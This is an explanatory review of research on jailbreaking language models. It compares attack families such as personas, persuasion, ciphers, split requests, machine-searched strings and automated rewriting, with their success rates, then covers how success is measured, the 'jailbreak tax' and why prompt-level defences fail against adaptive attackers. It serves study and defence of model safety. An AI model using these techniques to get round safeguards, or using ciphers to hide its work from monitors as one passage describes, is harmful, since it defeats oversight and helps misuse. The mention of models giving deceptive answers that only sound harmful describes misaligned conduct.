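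The researchers also repeated the attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January to August 2024. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 in February, all but one of the tracked attacks became less effective, and most of the hand-written and disguised ones largely stopped working. Attacks that used another model to rewrite the prompt stayed fairly stable. Results on GPT-4 changed much less over the same months.

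### Personas, authority and persuasion

An invented persona gives the model a character to play, and a false context presents the request as fiction, research or a game. Both exploit competing objectives, because refusing would mean breaking character or abandoning the story.

Giarrusso and colleagues measured this in a red-teaming challenge with 48 participants from a master's course at Sapienza University of Rome. Each spent two hours attacking Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, on tasks such as getting it to show bias, give harmful information or reveal a hidden word. Of their 1,364 conversations, 185 succeeded. Personas and false contexts appeared in about half of the conversations, and 15.1 per cent of these succeeded, compared with 6.4 per cent of plain requests. The participants chose their own techniques and usually combined several, so the rates don't isolate the effect of any one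 technique.

On stronger models, fixed versions of these prompts have almost stopped working. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated it harmful. One set of attacks put every request into each of six fixed templates, including a role-play, an encyclopaedia article and several disguises. In nearly 47,000 attempts on each model, these templates worked 80 times on Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Claude Fable 5.

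| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals (part of the requests only) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Branching search through rewrites | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Persuasion works on models partly because they learned from human conversation, in which people give reasons, cite experts and appeal to sympathy to get help. This susceptibility is hard to train away because honest users do the same. A nurse who asks about overdoses may well mention being a nurse, and the model usually can't check. Cruder claims of authority, such as pretending to be an administrator, are easier to dismiss. In Giarrusso and colleagues' challenge, 11.0 per cent of conversations that claimed special privileges succeeded, compared with 14.4 per cent of those that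 used persuasion.

In Franco's tests, persuasion also worked more often on Fable 5.1 than on its predecessor, Fable 5. Another AI model rewrote each request once to make it more persuasive, without seeing any reply. This worked on 0.42 per cent of requests to Fable 5 and 7.63 per cent of requests to Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the rise but probably not all of it, because the more elaborate search used the same new attacker and its success rate rose far less, from 5.02 to 8.75 per cent.

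### Disguised text and divided tasks

Disguise attacks put a request into a cipher, a less-used language or a format resembling computer code. They exploit mismatched generalisation, so they work only if the model can read the disguise. Chu and colleagues found that questions in Zulu got forbidden answers 79 per cent of the time from GPT-3.5 and 76 per cent from GPT-4, but 4 per cent from ChatGLM3 and 1 per cent from Google's PaLM 2. The two weaker models probably gave few harmful answers because they didn't understand the questions.

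Hong and colleagues tested more recent models with 100 harmful requests and found the same unevenness. An attack that presents the request as a programming task worked on 68 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and 94 per cent to GPT-4.1. All 16 attacks they ran on these models averaged 11 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4 and 39 per cent on GPT-4.1. On GPT-5.2, most fixed disguises scored close to zero.

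Franco concludes from the failure of the fixed templates that disguise alone is no longer a viable attack on leading models. Experts still use disguise, however. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembles 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards, and 19 used ciphers. These ciphers disguised the model's answers as well as the questions, which is useful against a classifier that reads both. The collection is not a random sample, and the number of jailbreaks that used ciphers doesn't indicate how often they worked. But it suggests that a disguise too weak to succeed alone can still help as part of a larger attack.

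Splitting attacks exploit a model's tendency to judge the pieces of a task separately. Within one prompt, the attacker supplies innocent-looking fragments and has the model combine them, so the harmful request never appears in full. JailbreakRadar found that its splitting attack worked on 63 per cent of questions, and on 36 per cent with all eight defences in place, the highest rate of any attack tested against all eight. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the most successful attack on Gemini 3 Flash, at 36 per cent, disguised fragments and had the model reconstruct them. But Franco's six templates, one of which also split up the request, hardly ever worked on Anthropic's models.

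### Searches by machine

A machine-searched string is a sequence of characters, often meaningless to a person, that makes a model less likely to refuse a request when added to it. An attacker with the model's weights builds the string through hundreds of small, calculated changes. These changes exploit features of the input that affect whether the model refuses but not what the input means.

In JailbreakRadar, the best-known method of this kind worked on 57 per cent of the questions when Chu and colleagues ran the search separately on each of five open-weight models. When they reused strings found on one small model against eight others, the rate was 35 per cent, lower than the 40 per cent of questions those models answered when asked plainly. The strings are also easy to recognise, and a check for improbable text reduced the rate on the original five models from 57 to 9 per cent. The search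 is also slow, taking an average of 36 hours per model for all 160 questions, compared with about 12 for a method that has another AI rewrite the prompt.

Attackers can reuse strings that someone else has already found without any extra work. In the Rome challenge, 12 of the 51 conversations that relied on published strings succeeded (23.5 per cent). This was the highest success rate in the challenge, although its target, Minerva-7B, is much easier to attack than a leading commercial model.

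Attackers without access to the target's weights can use another model to rewrite the prompt. The attacking model generates a prompt and revises the framing after each refusal. More elaborate versions develop several rewrites at once and drop the weak ones. Developers can train a model against fixed wording, but these methods produce new wording for every request, and each refusal gives the attacker information about what to change.

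This family has proved the most durable in direct tests. In JailbreakRadar, the branching version worked on 65 per cent of questions, and still worked on 19 per cent with all eight defences. In Franco's study, it was the most successful method against each of the three Anthropic models, with success rates of 5 to 9 per cent. For both Fable models, more than half the successes came at the first of three steps, and deeper searching added progressively less.

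The choice of attacking model can matter as much as the method. Hong and colleagues tested an attack in which a helper model writes part of the prompt, using four helpers against the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. The success rate ranged from 27 to 61 per cent. The best helper was Vicuna-13B, an old model with little refusal training, which never refused. GPT-5.2 is far more capable, but it refused 14 per cent of the time and succeeded only 42 per cent of the time. The helpers also succeeded on different requests, and at least one of the four worked on 88 per cent of the requests.

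### Long contexts, gradual escalation, repetition and other media

Language models pick up patterns from their prompts, so a user can teach one a format by showing it a few samples. Some attackers fill the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers forbidden questions, so that continuing the pattern means answering the next one. As in the earlier calculation about sarcasm, each example shifts the odds a little further, and models that accept longer prompts have room for more examples.

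Comparative evidence on this family is mixed and mostly covers short versions. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, an attack that combined planted examples with text optimised using the models' weights worked on 81 to 98 per cent of requests to four small open-weight models. Franco's six templates, one of which also planted examples, barely worked. Neither experiment measured the effect of hundreds of examples on a leading commercial model.

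Gradual escalation begins with innocent questions and moves towards the forbidden one over several turns. Each message seems a small step from the last, and the model's earlier answers become part of the context it tends to stay consistent with. In the Rome challenge, 12 of the 36 conversations that used only this technique succeeded (33 per cent), compared with an overall success rate of 14 per cent. But the sample is small, and some tasks were far easier than others.

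Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether a stronger model could recognise the attacks. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful conversations, some of them single-turn, and it identified 65.9 per cent as jailbreak attempts. When they added their classification of techniques to its instructions, the figure rose to 78.0 per cent. The test used only attacks, so it doesn't show how many ordinary conversations GPT-5 would have flagged.

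Repeated sampling asks a model the same question many times. It works because a model picks its words partly by chance, so one that usually refuses may sometimes answer. Chu and colleagues asked five open-weight models each question under 50 different settings for choosing words, and counted a success if any of the 50 answers was harmful. The success rate was 68 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent when they asked once. The rate rose from 31 to 72 per cent for Llama 2 but only from 39 to 44 per cent for Llama 3.1, so the method depends heavily on how firmly a model refuses. Having 50 chances per question also gave this attack an advantage over those that Chu and colleagues judged on a single answer per prompt.

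Images and audio give an attacker a way round protections that developers built mainly for text. A filter that reads only typed words will miss a request inside a picture, and the model's safety training may have included few pictures of harmful requests. These comparisons give no separate success rate for images or audio. Chu and colleagues tested only text, as did Hong and colleagues. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) includes converting text into images among its techniques but combines it with others, so a successful attack can't be attributed to the image alone.

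### What still works on current models

Timm and colleagues' study is the full report behind FAR.AI's finding that two leading models withstood its attacks and two did not. It is also the best evidence on whether the older families still matter when attackers combine them. The researchers gathered 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code collections and online forums. These included personas, false authority, planted examples, disguises and fixed follow-up messages. The researchers rewrote most of the techniques because they expected developers to have blocked the exact prompts already in circulation. They then tested 1,000 random combinations, and 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose, on 360 requests about hacking and mass-casualty weapons.

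Timm and colleagues called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons. On SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the expert's were universal. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random combinations and 231 of the expert's were. No combination was universal on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Old techniques therefore remain highly effective on some current models, especially when the attacker knows which to combine. The expert mostly relied on a small set of techniques that each raised the success rate, while random combinations often included techniques that had no effect or lowered it.

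These results don't necessarily conflict with Franco's, whose branching search got harmful answers from Fable 5 on 5 per cent of requests. Franco counted individual successes across ten categories, including insults and misinformation, whereas Timm and colleagues looked for techniques that work reliably in especially dangerous fields. In cybersecurity, which both studies covered, Franco's search succeeded on only 0.6 per cent of requests to Fable 5. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adjust to the target's replies, because running them at this scale would have cost too much, though they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

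Some families of attack have therefore weakened more than others. Well-known prompts and simple disguises, used unchanged and alone, have almost no effect on the Anthropic models in these tests. The ideas behind them still work on less protected models, and apparently also for experts who build them into larger attacks. Prompts that another model writes afresh for each request have lasted best, but their success rates on the strongest models are now below 10 per cent, whereas JailbreakRadar recorded over 60 per cent on older models. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the size of the drop is approximate.

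A newer model can also get worse in some respects while it improves in others. SpaceXAI eliminated all ten universal biology jailbreaks that the expert's combinations had exposed on Grok 4.3, but Grok 4.5 had as many or more in the other four fields. On child-safety requests, the branching search's success rate fell from 10.2 per cent on Fable 5 to 5.5 per cent on Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 was much easier to persuade.

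### Why these comparisons cannot rank attacks for all models

A comparison under fixed conditions tests every attack with the same requests, judge and target, and ideally a similar budget. If one attack then does much better than another, the difference is probably due to the attacks and not to easier requests or a more lenient judge. Such a comparison can support the conclusion that translating requests into Zulu worked better than a simple encoding on a particular version of GPT-4 with particular settings, but it is much riskier to assume the same for other models.

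One reason is that each model has its own weak points. In Hong and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 was most vulnerable to requests disguised as programming tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash to requests reconstructed from fragments. GPT-5.2 was most vulnerable to an automatic search that varies existing jailbreak prompts. In JailbreakRadar, a single small filter had almost eliminated this type of attack. An attack can also score badly because the model failed to understand it, which doesn't make the model safer. Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 55 per cent of plain requests but to an average of only 25 per cent when Hong and colleagues added an attack.

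Rankings of whole families are even less stable, because they depend on which attacks the researchers included. On the commercially hosted models, disguise attacks led by 2.3 percentage points but fell 1.7 points behind when Hong and colleagues left out one especially successful method. On the small open-weight models, attacks assisted by another model led by 3.9 points but trailed by 2.0 without their best method.

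The service around a model also affects the score. Franco got some reply to 91 per cent of the persuasive and branching-search prompts sent to Opus 4.8, but to only 56 per cent of those sent to Fable 5. Among prompts that got a reply, the branching search succeeded about equally often on Opus 4.8 (10.1 per cent) and Fable 5 (9.7 per cent), while persuasion succeeded much more often on Opus 4.8 (3.1 per cent compared with 0.7). Fable 5 therefore scored lower under the branching search mostly because more of the prompts sent to it got no reply. Withholding replies protects the public, but it reveals little about how the model would behave behind a service that let more answers through.

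The average success rate across attacks can be especially misleading for a developer. In Hong and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 had the lowest average, at 4.7 per cent, but the most effective attack against it succeeded 41.8 per cent of the time. An attacker who knows which attack that is has no reason to use the others.

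## What a measured success rate does and does not show

An attack success rate depends on which harmful requests researchers send, how many times they try each one, which judge assesses the answers, and which rule turns the judge's verdicts into a result for each request. A common rule counts a request as answered if any try worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate is then a share of requests, not of attempts. An attack that fails 99 times on a request and works once counts as a full success for that request.

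Some of the requests that researchers use are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 questions from JailbreakRadar, 31 to 52 per cent of which models had answered without any attack. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it would not break a company's rules on any sensible reading. Of the ten questions about political activities, they found only one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found other faults in older collections. In one popular set of 520 requests, 24 asked for instructions for making a bomb, so how a model handled that one subject had an outsized effect on its score.

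### How the number of tries changes the rate

If each try has the same chance p of success, and the result of one try doesn't affect the next, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each try has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. An attacker who makes 100 tries therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, even though the model refuses 99 per cent of tries on average.

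Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model. The first, which varies the settings that control how the model chooses words, had a success rate of 89 per cent. The second, which searches for meaningless strings, had a success rate of 31 per cent. But the first attack's result was based on the most harmful-looking of 392 answers to each request, while the second's was based on a single answer. Even a 1 per cent chance of success per try gives a 98 per cent chance of at least one success in 392 tries, so the two rates don't show which method is better.

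They also sent each of JailbreakRadar's questions, unaltered, to the smallest Llama 2 chat model 50 times, with the randomness of its word choice set very high. For 83 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 50 answers counted as harmful. The best of the 17 attacks in JailbreakRadar had scored 88 per cent on that model, though with a different judge. A new attack that uses 50 tries therefore needs to beat 50 repetitions of the unaltered question.

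The formula works for a single request, but a test set usually mixes requests with very different chances of success. Each column of this table describes a set with an average chance of 1 per cent per try.

| Tries per request | Every request at 1% | Half at 2%, half at 0% | Most near 0%, a few much higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 37% |

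Real models often resemble the last column. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined repeated attacks on leading models with 159 harmful requests. The success rate for each request followed the simple formula, but the average across all requests rose much more slowly because many had a tiny chance of success on each attempt.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives a formula for this case. It assumes that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. After many tries at the same requests, the success rate is about

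1 − C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant and α is small when many requests are nearly hopeless. In the last column α is 0.1, so making ten times as many tries removes only about a fifth of the remaining failures. An attacker who sends a fresh random request each time, and is content with an answer to any of them, is back to 63 per cent after 100 tries. Someone who needs one particular answer may be stuck with a request that almost never works.

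Repeated tries may also not be independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a run of 100 tries per request with an identical prompt and target settings that removed almost all randomness, so the researchers had in effect counted nearly the same answer 100 times. They recommend reporting how many distinct answers the tries produced. Tries are also not independent when the attack is adjusted after each refusal, which gives later tries a better chance of success than earlier ones.

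### Judges that disagree about the same answers

Most studies use an automatic judge because having people read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. Many early studies searched each answer for stock refusal phrases and counted everything else as a success, including empty or incoherent answers. Souly and colleagues got mostly such answers when they tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43 per cent for translating requests to GPT-4 into Scots Gaelic.

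To measure the error, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The search for refusal phrases gave scores that were on average 0.48 higher than the human ratings. Its ranking of the attacks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse. StrongREJECT, the judge that Souly and colleagues developed, gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages marks for how specific and how convincing the answer is. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human one.

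Later judges are better, but the choice between them still matters. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six judges that recur in recent research, using two sets of answers that people had labelled. One set contains 400 answers, including refusals, from four models under five attacks. The other contains 330 answers, excluding refusals, from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks. Five of the judges rely on a general-purpose language model, so Mu ran those five on the same model to make differences in method clearer. The sixth, HarmBench, is a classifier trained for the job.

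JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with people most often, on 92.3 per cent of the first set and 95.2 per cent of the second. StrongREJECT and HarmBench came next. JailbreakBench, which asks for one overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5 per cent of the second set. That is not much higher than the 78 per cent a judge would have scored by rejecting every answer, because people had labelled only 73 of the 330 answers as successes.

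Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench marked 85 of these answers as jailbreaks, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real ones. The resulting success rate of 26 per cent is still close to the 22 per cent that people found, because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. They won't cancel for an attack that mostly produces one kind of error. Mu's ranking of the judges is a little uncertain, since the team that built JADES also created the set of 400 answers, although JADES led on the other set too.

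Other judges differ far more. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, gave four judges the same 596 answers, about 45 per cent of which people had labelled as harmful. The last column of the table is calculated from Gao's other figures.

| Judge | Share of harmful answers it caught | Share of its "harmful" verdicts that people agreed with | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
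| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

A paper could therefore have reported a success rate of 3 or 53 per cent for the same answers. The three general-purpose models in the table are small, and Gao didn't tune the instructions given to them, so a leading model would probably do better. Instructions can matter even for a trained classifier. When Hong and colleagues re-judged identical answers, the HarmBench classifier's verdicts depended on how the forbidden behaviour was described.

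A judge can also make two equally safe models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful answers to half of all requests. On one model, the judge catches 90 per cent of the harmful answers but wrongly flags 30 per cent of the harmless ones, which gives a measured rate of 60 per cent. On the other, it catches 76 per cent and wrongly flags 16 per cent, which gives a rate of 46 per cent. The judge classifies 80 per cent of each model's answers correctly, so reporting its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

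Mu did not recompute any published ranking of attacks, but Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) show in *A Coin Flip for Safety* how one can change. They collected human labels for 6,642 answers from four open-weight models and found that four judges did only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench classifier was right about 90 per cent of the time in Gao's test and 88 per cent on Mu's first set, but here its accuracy fell as low as 45 per cent, on Llama 3.1's answers to plain requests. This sample was much harder, however, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so it contained few of the obvious refusals that are easy to judge.

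A judge's mistakes matter most when an attack makes many tries. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly marks 1 per cent of its answers as harmful. If the errors are independent, 100 tries have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one recorded success. Schwinn and colleagues tested an attack that makes up to 10,000 slightly altered tries per request. In one comparison it had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after they multiplied each rate by the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people had confirmed. They recommend collecting several apparent successes for each request before concluding that the model has answered it.

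### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model can comply with a harmful request and still give a wrong answer. In 2024, Souly and colleagues found signs that jailbreaks make answers worse. They applied 37 attacks to harmless exam questions, and also to harmful requests sent to a model without safety training, which would have answered them without a jailbreak. The attacks that were best at overcoming refusals elsewhere tended to lower the quality of these answers most.

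Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and defined it as

(accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) ÷ accuracy without it

"The Jailbreak Tax" measures how much accuracy a model loses when a jailbreak gets it to answer. Few people can reliably grade instructions for a bomb, so the researchers made models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse maths or biology. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to be about things like bombs, so that the model would refuse them without further training. They then ran eight kinds of attack and left out requests that the model still refused, so the tax measures the quality of the answers and not how often the attack works.

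Some attacks barely reduce a model's accuracy, while others reduce it by up to 92 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 94 per cent of a set of school maths problems right. An attack in which another model rewrites the prompt cut that accuracy by 91 per cent, so the model got only about 8 per cent of the problems right. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks of this kind got an answer more than 99 per cent of the time, yet jailbreaking reduced the model's accuracy by up to 26 per cent. Attacks with similar success rates often reduced accuracy by very different amounts. Larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy, and harder maths did not consistently lead to larger losses.

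In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found that jailbreaks reduce stronger models' performance less. They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, mostly in biology. They tested five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and ran Opus 4.6 again at maximum thinking effort. For every combination, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They did the same without a jailbreak.

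Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its accuracy, and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.7 per cent. These are relative losses, like the tax that Nikolić and colleagues defined. In absolute terms, Haiku's score fell by 20.4 percentage points and Opus's by 7.1. The relative gap is wider because Haiku's starting scores were lower, so each point lost was a larger share of them.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5: plain → jailbroken | Relative loss | Opus 4.6, maximum effort: plain → jailbroken | Relative loss |
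|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 6% |
| WMDP Bio (biology knowledge) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA cloning) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |

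Most of the loss for Opus came from the cloning questions. On the other four benchmarks, its average relative loss was about 3.5 per cent. Even when jailbroken, it scored higher on every benchmark than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker who jailbreaks the strongest model may therefore get better answers than an honest user of a slightly weaker one.

Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the difference between models to reading ability. Most of their jailbreaks used ciphers, and Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. This may also explain why Nikolić and colleagues found no benefit from larger models, since rewriting a question can remove information that no model can restore, while a cipher keeps all of it for a model that can decode it. Longer jailbreaks also tended to reduce performance more. The cloning questions were an extreme case, where the typical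 jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens.

Jailbreaks reduce performance more on reasoning than on recall. Across all the models, scores fell by a relative average of 21.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 12.0 per cent on WMDP Bio. Without any jailbreak, letting the models reason before answering raised their scores by 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond but by only 1 point on WMDP Bio. Five benchmarks are too few to firmly link larger losses to a greater need for reasoning, particularly as the benchmarks also differ in subject and question length.

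The loss was larger when the model had to carry out a whole task. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals worked through 30 open-ended biology tasks, searching the web and delegating parts of the work to other AI agents. It scored 58.6 per cent without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced that score by an average of 40.0 per cent, or about 23 percentage points, with individual reductions ranging from 1.7 to 75.6 per cent.

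Small losses in accuracy can compound when each step of a task depends on the last. Suppose a task takes ten correct steps and the model gets each one right as often as Opus 4.6 answers a GPQA Diamond question correctly. It would complete the task 45 per cent of the time without a jailbreak and 26 per cent of the time with one. A 6 per cent loss per step therefore becomes a loss of about 43 per cent over the whole task. An attacker who can check each step and repeat the ones that fail would lose less.

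The 40 per cent figure is uncertain for another reason. The cipher attacks were supposed to keep the agent writing in cipher throughout, so that a monitor could not read its work, but between about a quarter and three-quarters of its turns slipped into plain text, and a real monitor might have stopped the agent. On the other hand, the researchers adapted jailbreaks meant for single questions, and one designed for agents might preserve more of the model's ability.

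Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model much less useful. Most of their 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, but Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost only 2 per cent of its accuracy under the strongest attack on those classifiers.

### What biology questions leave out

Many of the jailbreaks in the study came from attempts to get past safeguards against biological weapons. Zhu and colleagues measured the losses on harmless biology questions as a proxy for harmful requests. These questions draw on related knowledge, and a computer can mark thousands of them without anyone producing dangerous text. However, the researchers assume that the losses would carry over to harmful requests.

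Multiple-choice scores understate the damage. WMDP Bio gives four options per question, so guessing alone would get about a quarter of the questions right. Haiku 4.5's score fell from 82.2 to 55.1 per cent, a relative loss of 33 per cent. Counting only the part of the score above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, the loss is 47 per cent. The model also has the right answer among its options, whereas someone trying to make a weapon has no such list and may not know which questions to ask.

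A model may also withhold information when a request is harmful but not when it is harmless. Schwinn and colleagues cite research in which models responded to harmful requests with deceptive answers that only sounded harmful. A test on ordinary biology questions would miss this behaviour, and an automatic judge might count the deceptive answers as successes.

The questions also don't test whether a person could use the answers. Making a biological weapon requires materials, equipment, practical skill and the ability to notice when the model is wrong. The same jailbreak tax can matter much more to a novice, who could lose months to a fluent error, than to an expert, who might correct it at once.

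Accuracy also doesn't measure how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do. Nikolić and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether the attacker could have found the same help elsewhere, such as through an internet search. A jailbreak that leaves the model's accuracy intact adds little danger if the answer is in a textbook. Even one that greatly reduces accuracy could still be dangerous if the model provides information the attacker couldn't have learned any other way.

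## Why prompt-level defences fail when the attacker adapts

Many of the prompt-level defences that a business can add to someone else's model stopped nearly every attack in their inventors' tests, but later failed to stop most attacks designed to beat them.

### Old attacks and new attackers

A static test runs a defence against a fixed list of attacks, usually ones already published. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works, watches how it responds and keeps changing the attack.

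Suppose a school blocks every web page that contains the word "casino". The filter scores 100 per cent on a list of 100 gambling sites that all use the word. That score is accurate only for the sites on the list, because a site owner who learns of the rule can write "gaming lounge" instead and get through.

Defences for image classifiers had already failed in the same way. In 2013 and 2014 researchers showed that small changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, and many proposed defences followed. Variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences that leading conferences had published. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered images. Training did give some lasting resistance, but only when researchers kept computing new attacks against the classifier as it trained, and only against the kinds of change used in those attacks.

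Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that tests of language-model defences had become worse than tests of image classifiers were a decade earlier. When they tried a standard prompt injection on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, it never worked. An automated search that adjusted its attacks to the model's responses succeeded in 75 per cent of the same scenarios. Any defence added to that model, even one that did nothing, would therefore have scored perfectly on a static test using the standard attack.

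### Warnings and reminders

The simplest defence is to tell the model to follow its safety rules. An operator can put a safety reminder in the system prompt, show the model a few sample refusals, or repeat the rules after the user's message so that the model reads them last. Two well-known versions come from work on prompt injection. In Spotlighting, the operator puts special markers around trusted text and tells the model to pay more attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material.

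Many attacks give the model a reason to comply, which these methods don't address. They are based on the idea that attacks distract the model and that extra emphasis will bring it back to its task. If someone invents a job that would justify a dangerous question, reminding the model of the rules doesn't help it check the story.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) measured how much individual defences reduced the success of five representative jailbreaks on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. A safety reminder reduced it by an average of 18 per cent, and sample refusals reduced it by 12 per cent. The best combination of the two reduced it by 30 per cent, but also lowered a score for the quality of ordinary answers by 14 per cent. RPO, which automatically searches for a protective text to add to the prompt, reduced attack success by only 2 per cent, even though none of the attacks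 had been adjusted to beat it.

Reminders also help least when the model is already well trained. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, found that repeating the rules made GPT-5 Mini somewhat more robust but slightly less capable. They then trained the model to follow higher-ranking instructions more reliably. After this training, reminders and similar additions improved robustness little and reduced capability more than before, and some made the model less robust.

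### Ranking the operator above the user

A reminder works only if the model gives it more weight than what the user types. Developers therefore train models to rank instructions by their source. In OpenAI's version, the company's own rules come first, then instructions from the business that built the application, then the user's, and finally text from tools, such as the contents of a web page.

Guo and colleagues define the ranking precisely. Start with B₀, the set of all possible answers. Let Cᵢ be the answers that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the top. Then

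Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer belongs to both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose a bank tells its assistant to answer only in English. If a customer asks for a reply of under 50 words, the assistant should comply, because it can follow both instructions. But it should ignore a request for a reply in French, because no answer would satisfy both.

Models follow the rule imperfectly because they learned it from examples, as they did refusal. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations with user requests that either asked directly for something the system prompt forbade or would naturally lead to it. On average the models kept to the system prompt 84.6 per cent of the time, so an ordinary request overrode it about 15 per cent of the time. Stricter wording in the system prompt helped some models and not others. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at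 Inference Time* (2026) attributes such failures to models internally giving too much weight to the user's request.

Better training reduces this weakness. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini by rewarding it for obeying the higher-ranking instruction when messages conflicted. Another model, without safety guardrails, wrote the conflicting messages and revised them after each failure. A short program graded each answer, which left little room for dispute but limited the training to simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or avoiding a banned word.

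They then paid 127 people to attack the models, with a cash bounty for success, and let them refine their attacks. The attackers succeeded on 36.2 per cent of tasks with the original model and 11.7 per cent with the retrained one. Adding a second model to check the answers reduced the figure to 7.1 per cent. The improvement held against people who adapted their attacks, but an attacking model became steadily more successful as it trained against the unchanging defender.

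Ranking prevents a jailbreak only if some higher-ranking instruction forbids the request. Guo and colleagues therefore gave their retrained model a written safety policy in the system prompt. It behaved unsafely in 0.7 per cent of a fixed set of difficult conversations, compared with 6.6 per cent for the original model. Timm and colleagues recommend this kind of training so that users cannot switch off safety behaviour or redefine the model's role. They also recommend testing the model against combinations of techniques, since it may resist each one separately but fail when they are combined.

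### Altering the message and looking for odd text

Some defences change the user's message before the model reads it. A paraphrasing defence has another model restate the message. A random-alteration defence makes several copies, changes some characters in each, and compares the model's responses. Both rely on these changes disrupting attacks more than honest requests.

Suppose an attack uses a string of 20 tokens that works only if it is intact, and the service makes altered copies of each prompt in which every token has a 10 per cent chance of being changed. The string survives in 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, of the copies. If the service responds only when the model answers at least two of three altered copies, the attack succeeds about 4 per cent of the time. If the attacker instead uses a persuasive story that still works in 90 per cent of altered copies, the attack succeeds against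 the same defence about 97 per cent of the time.

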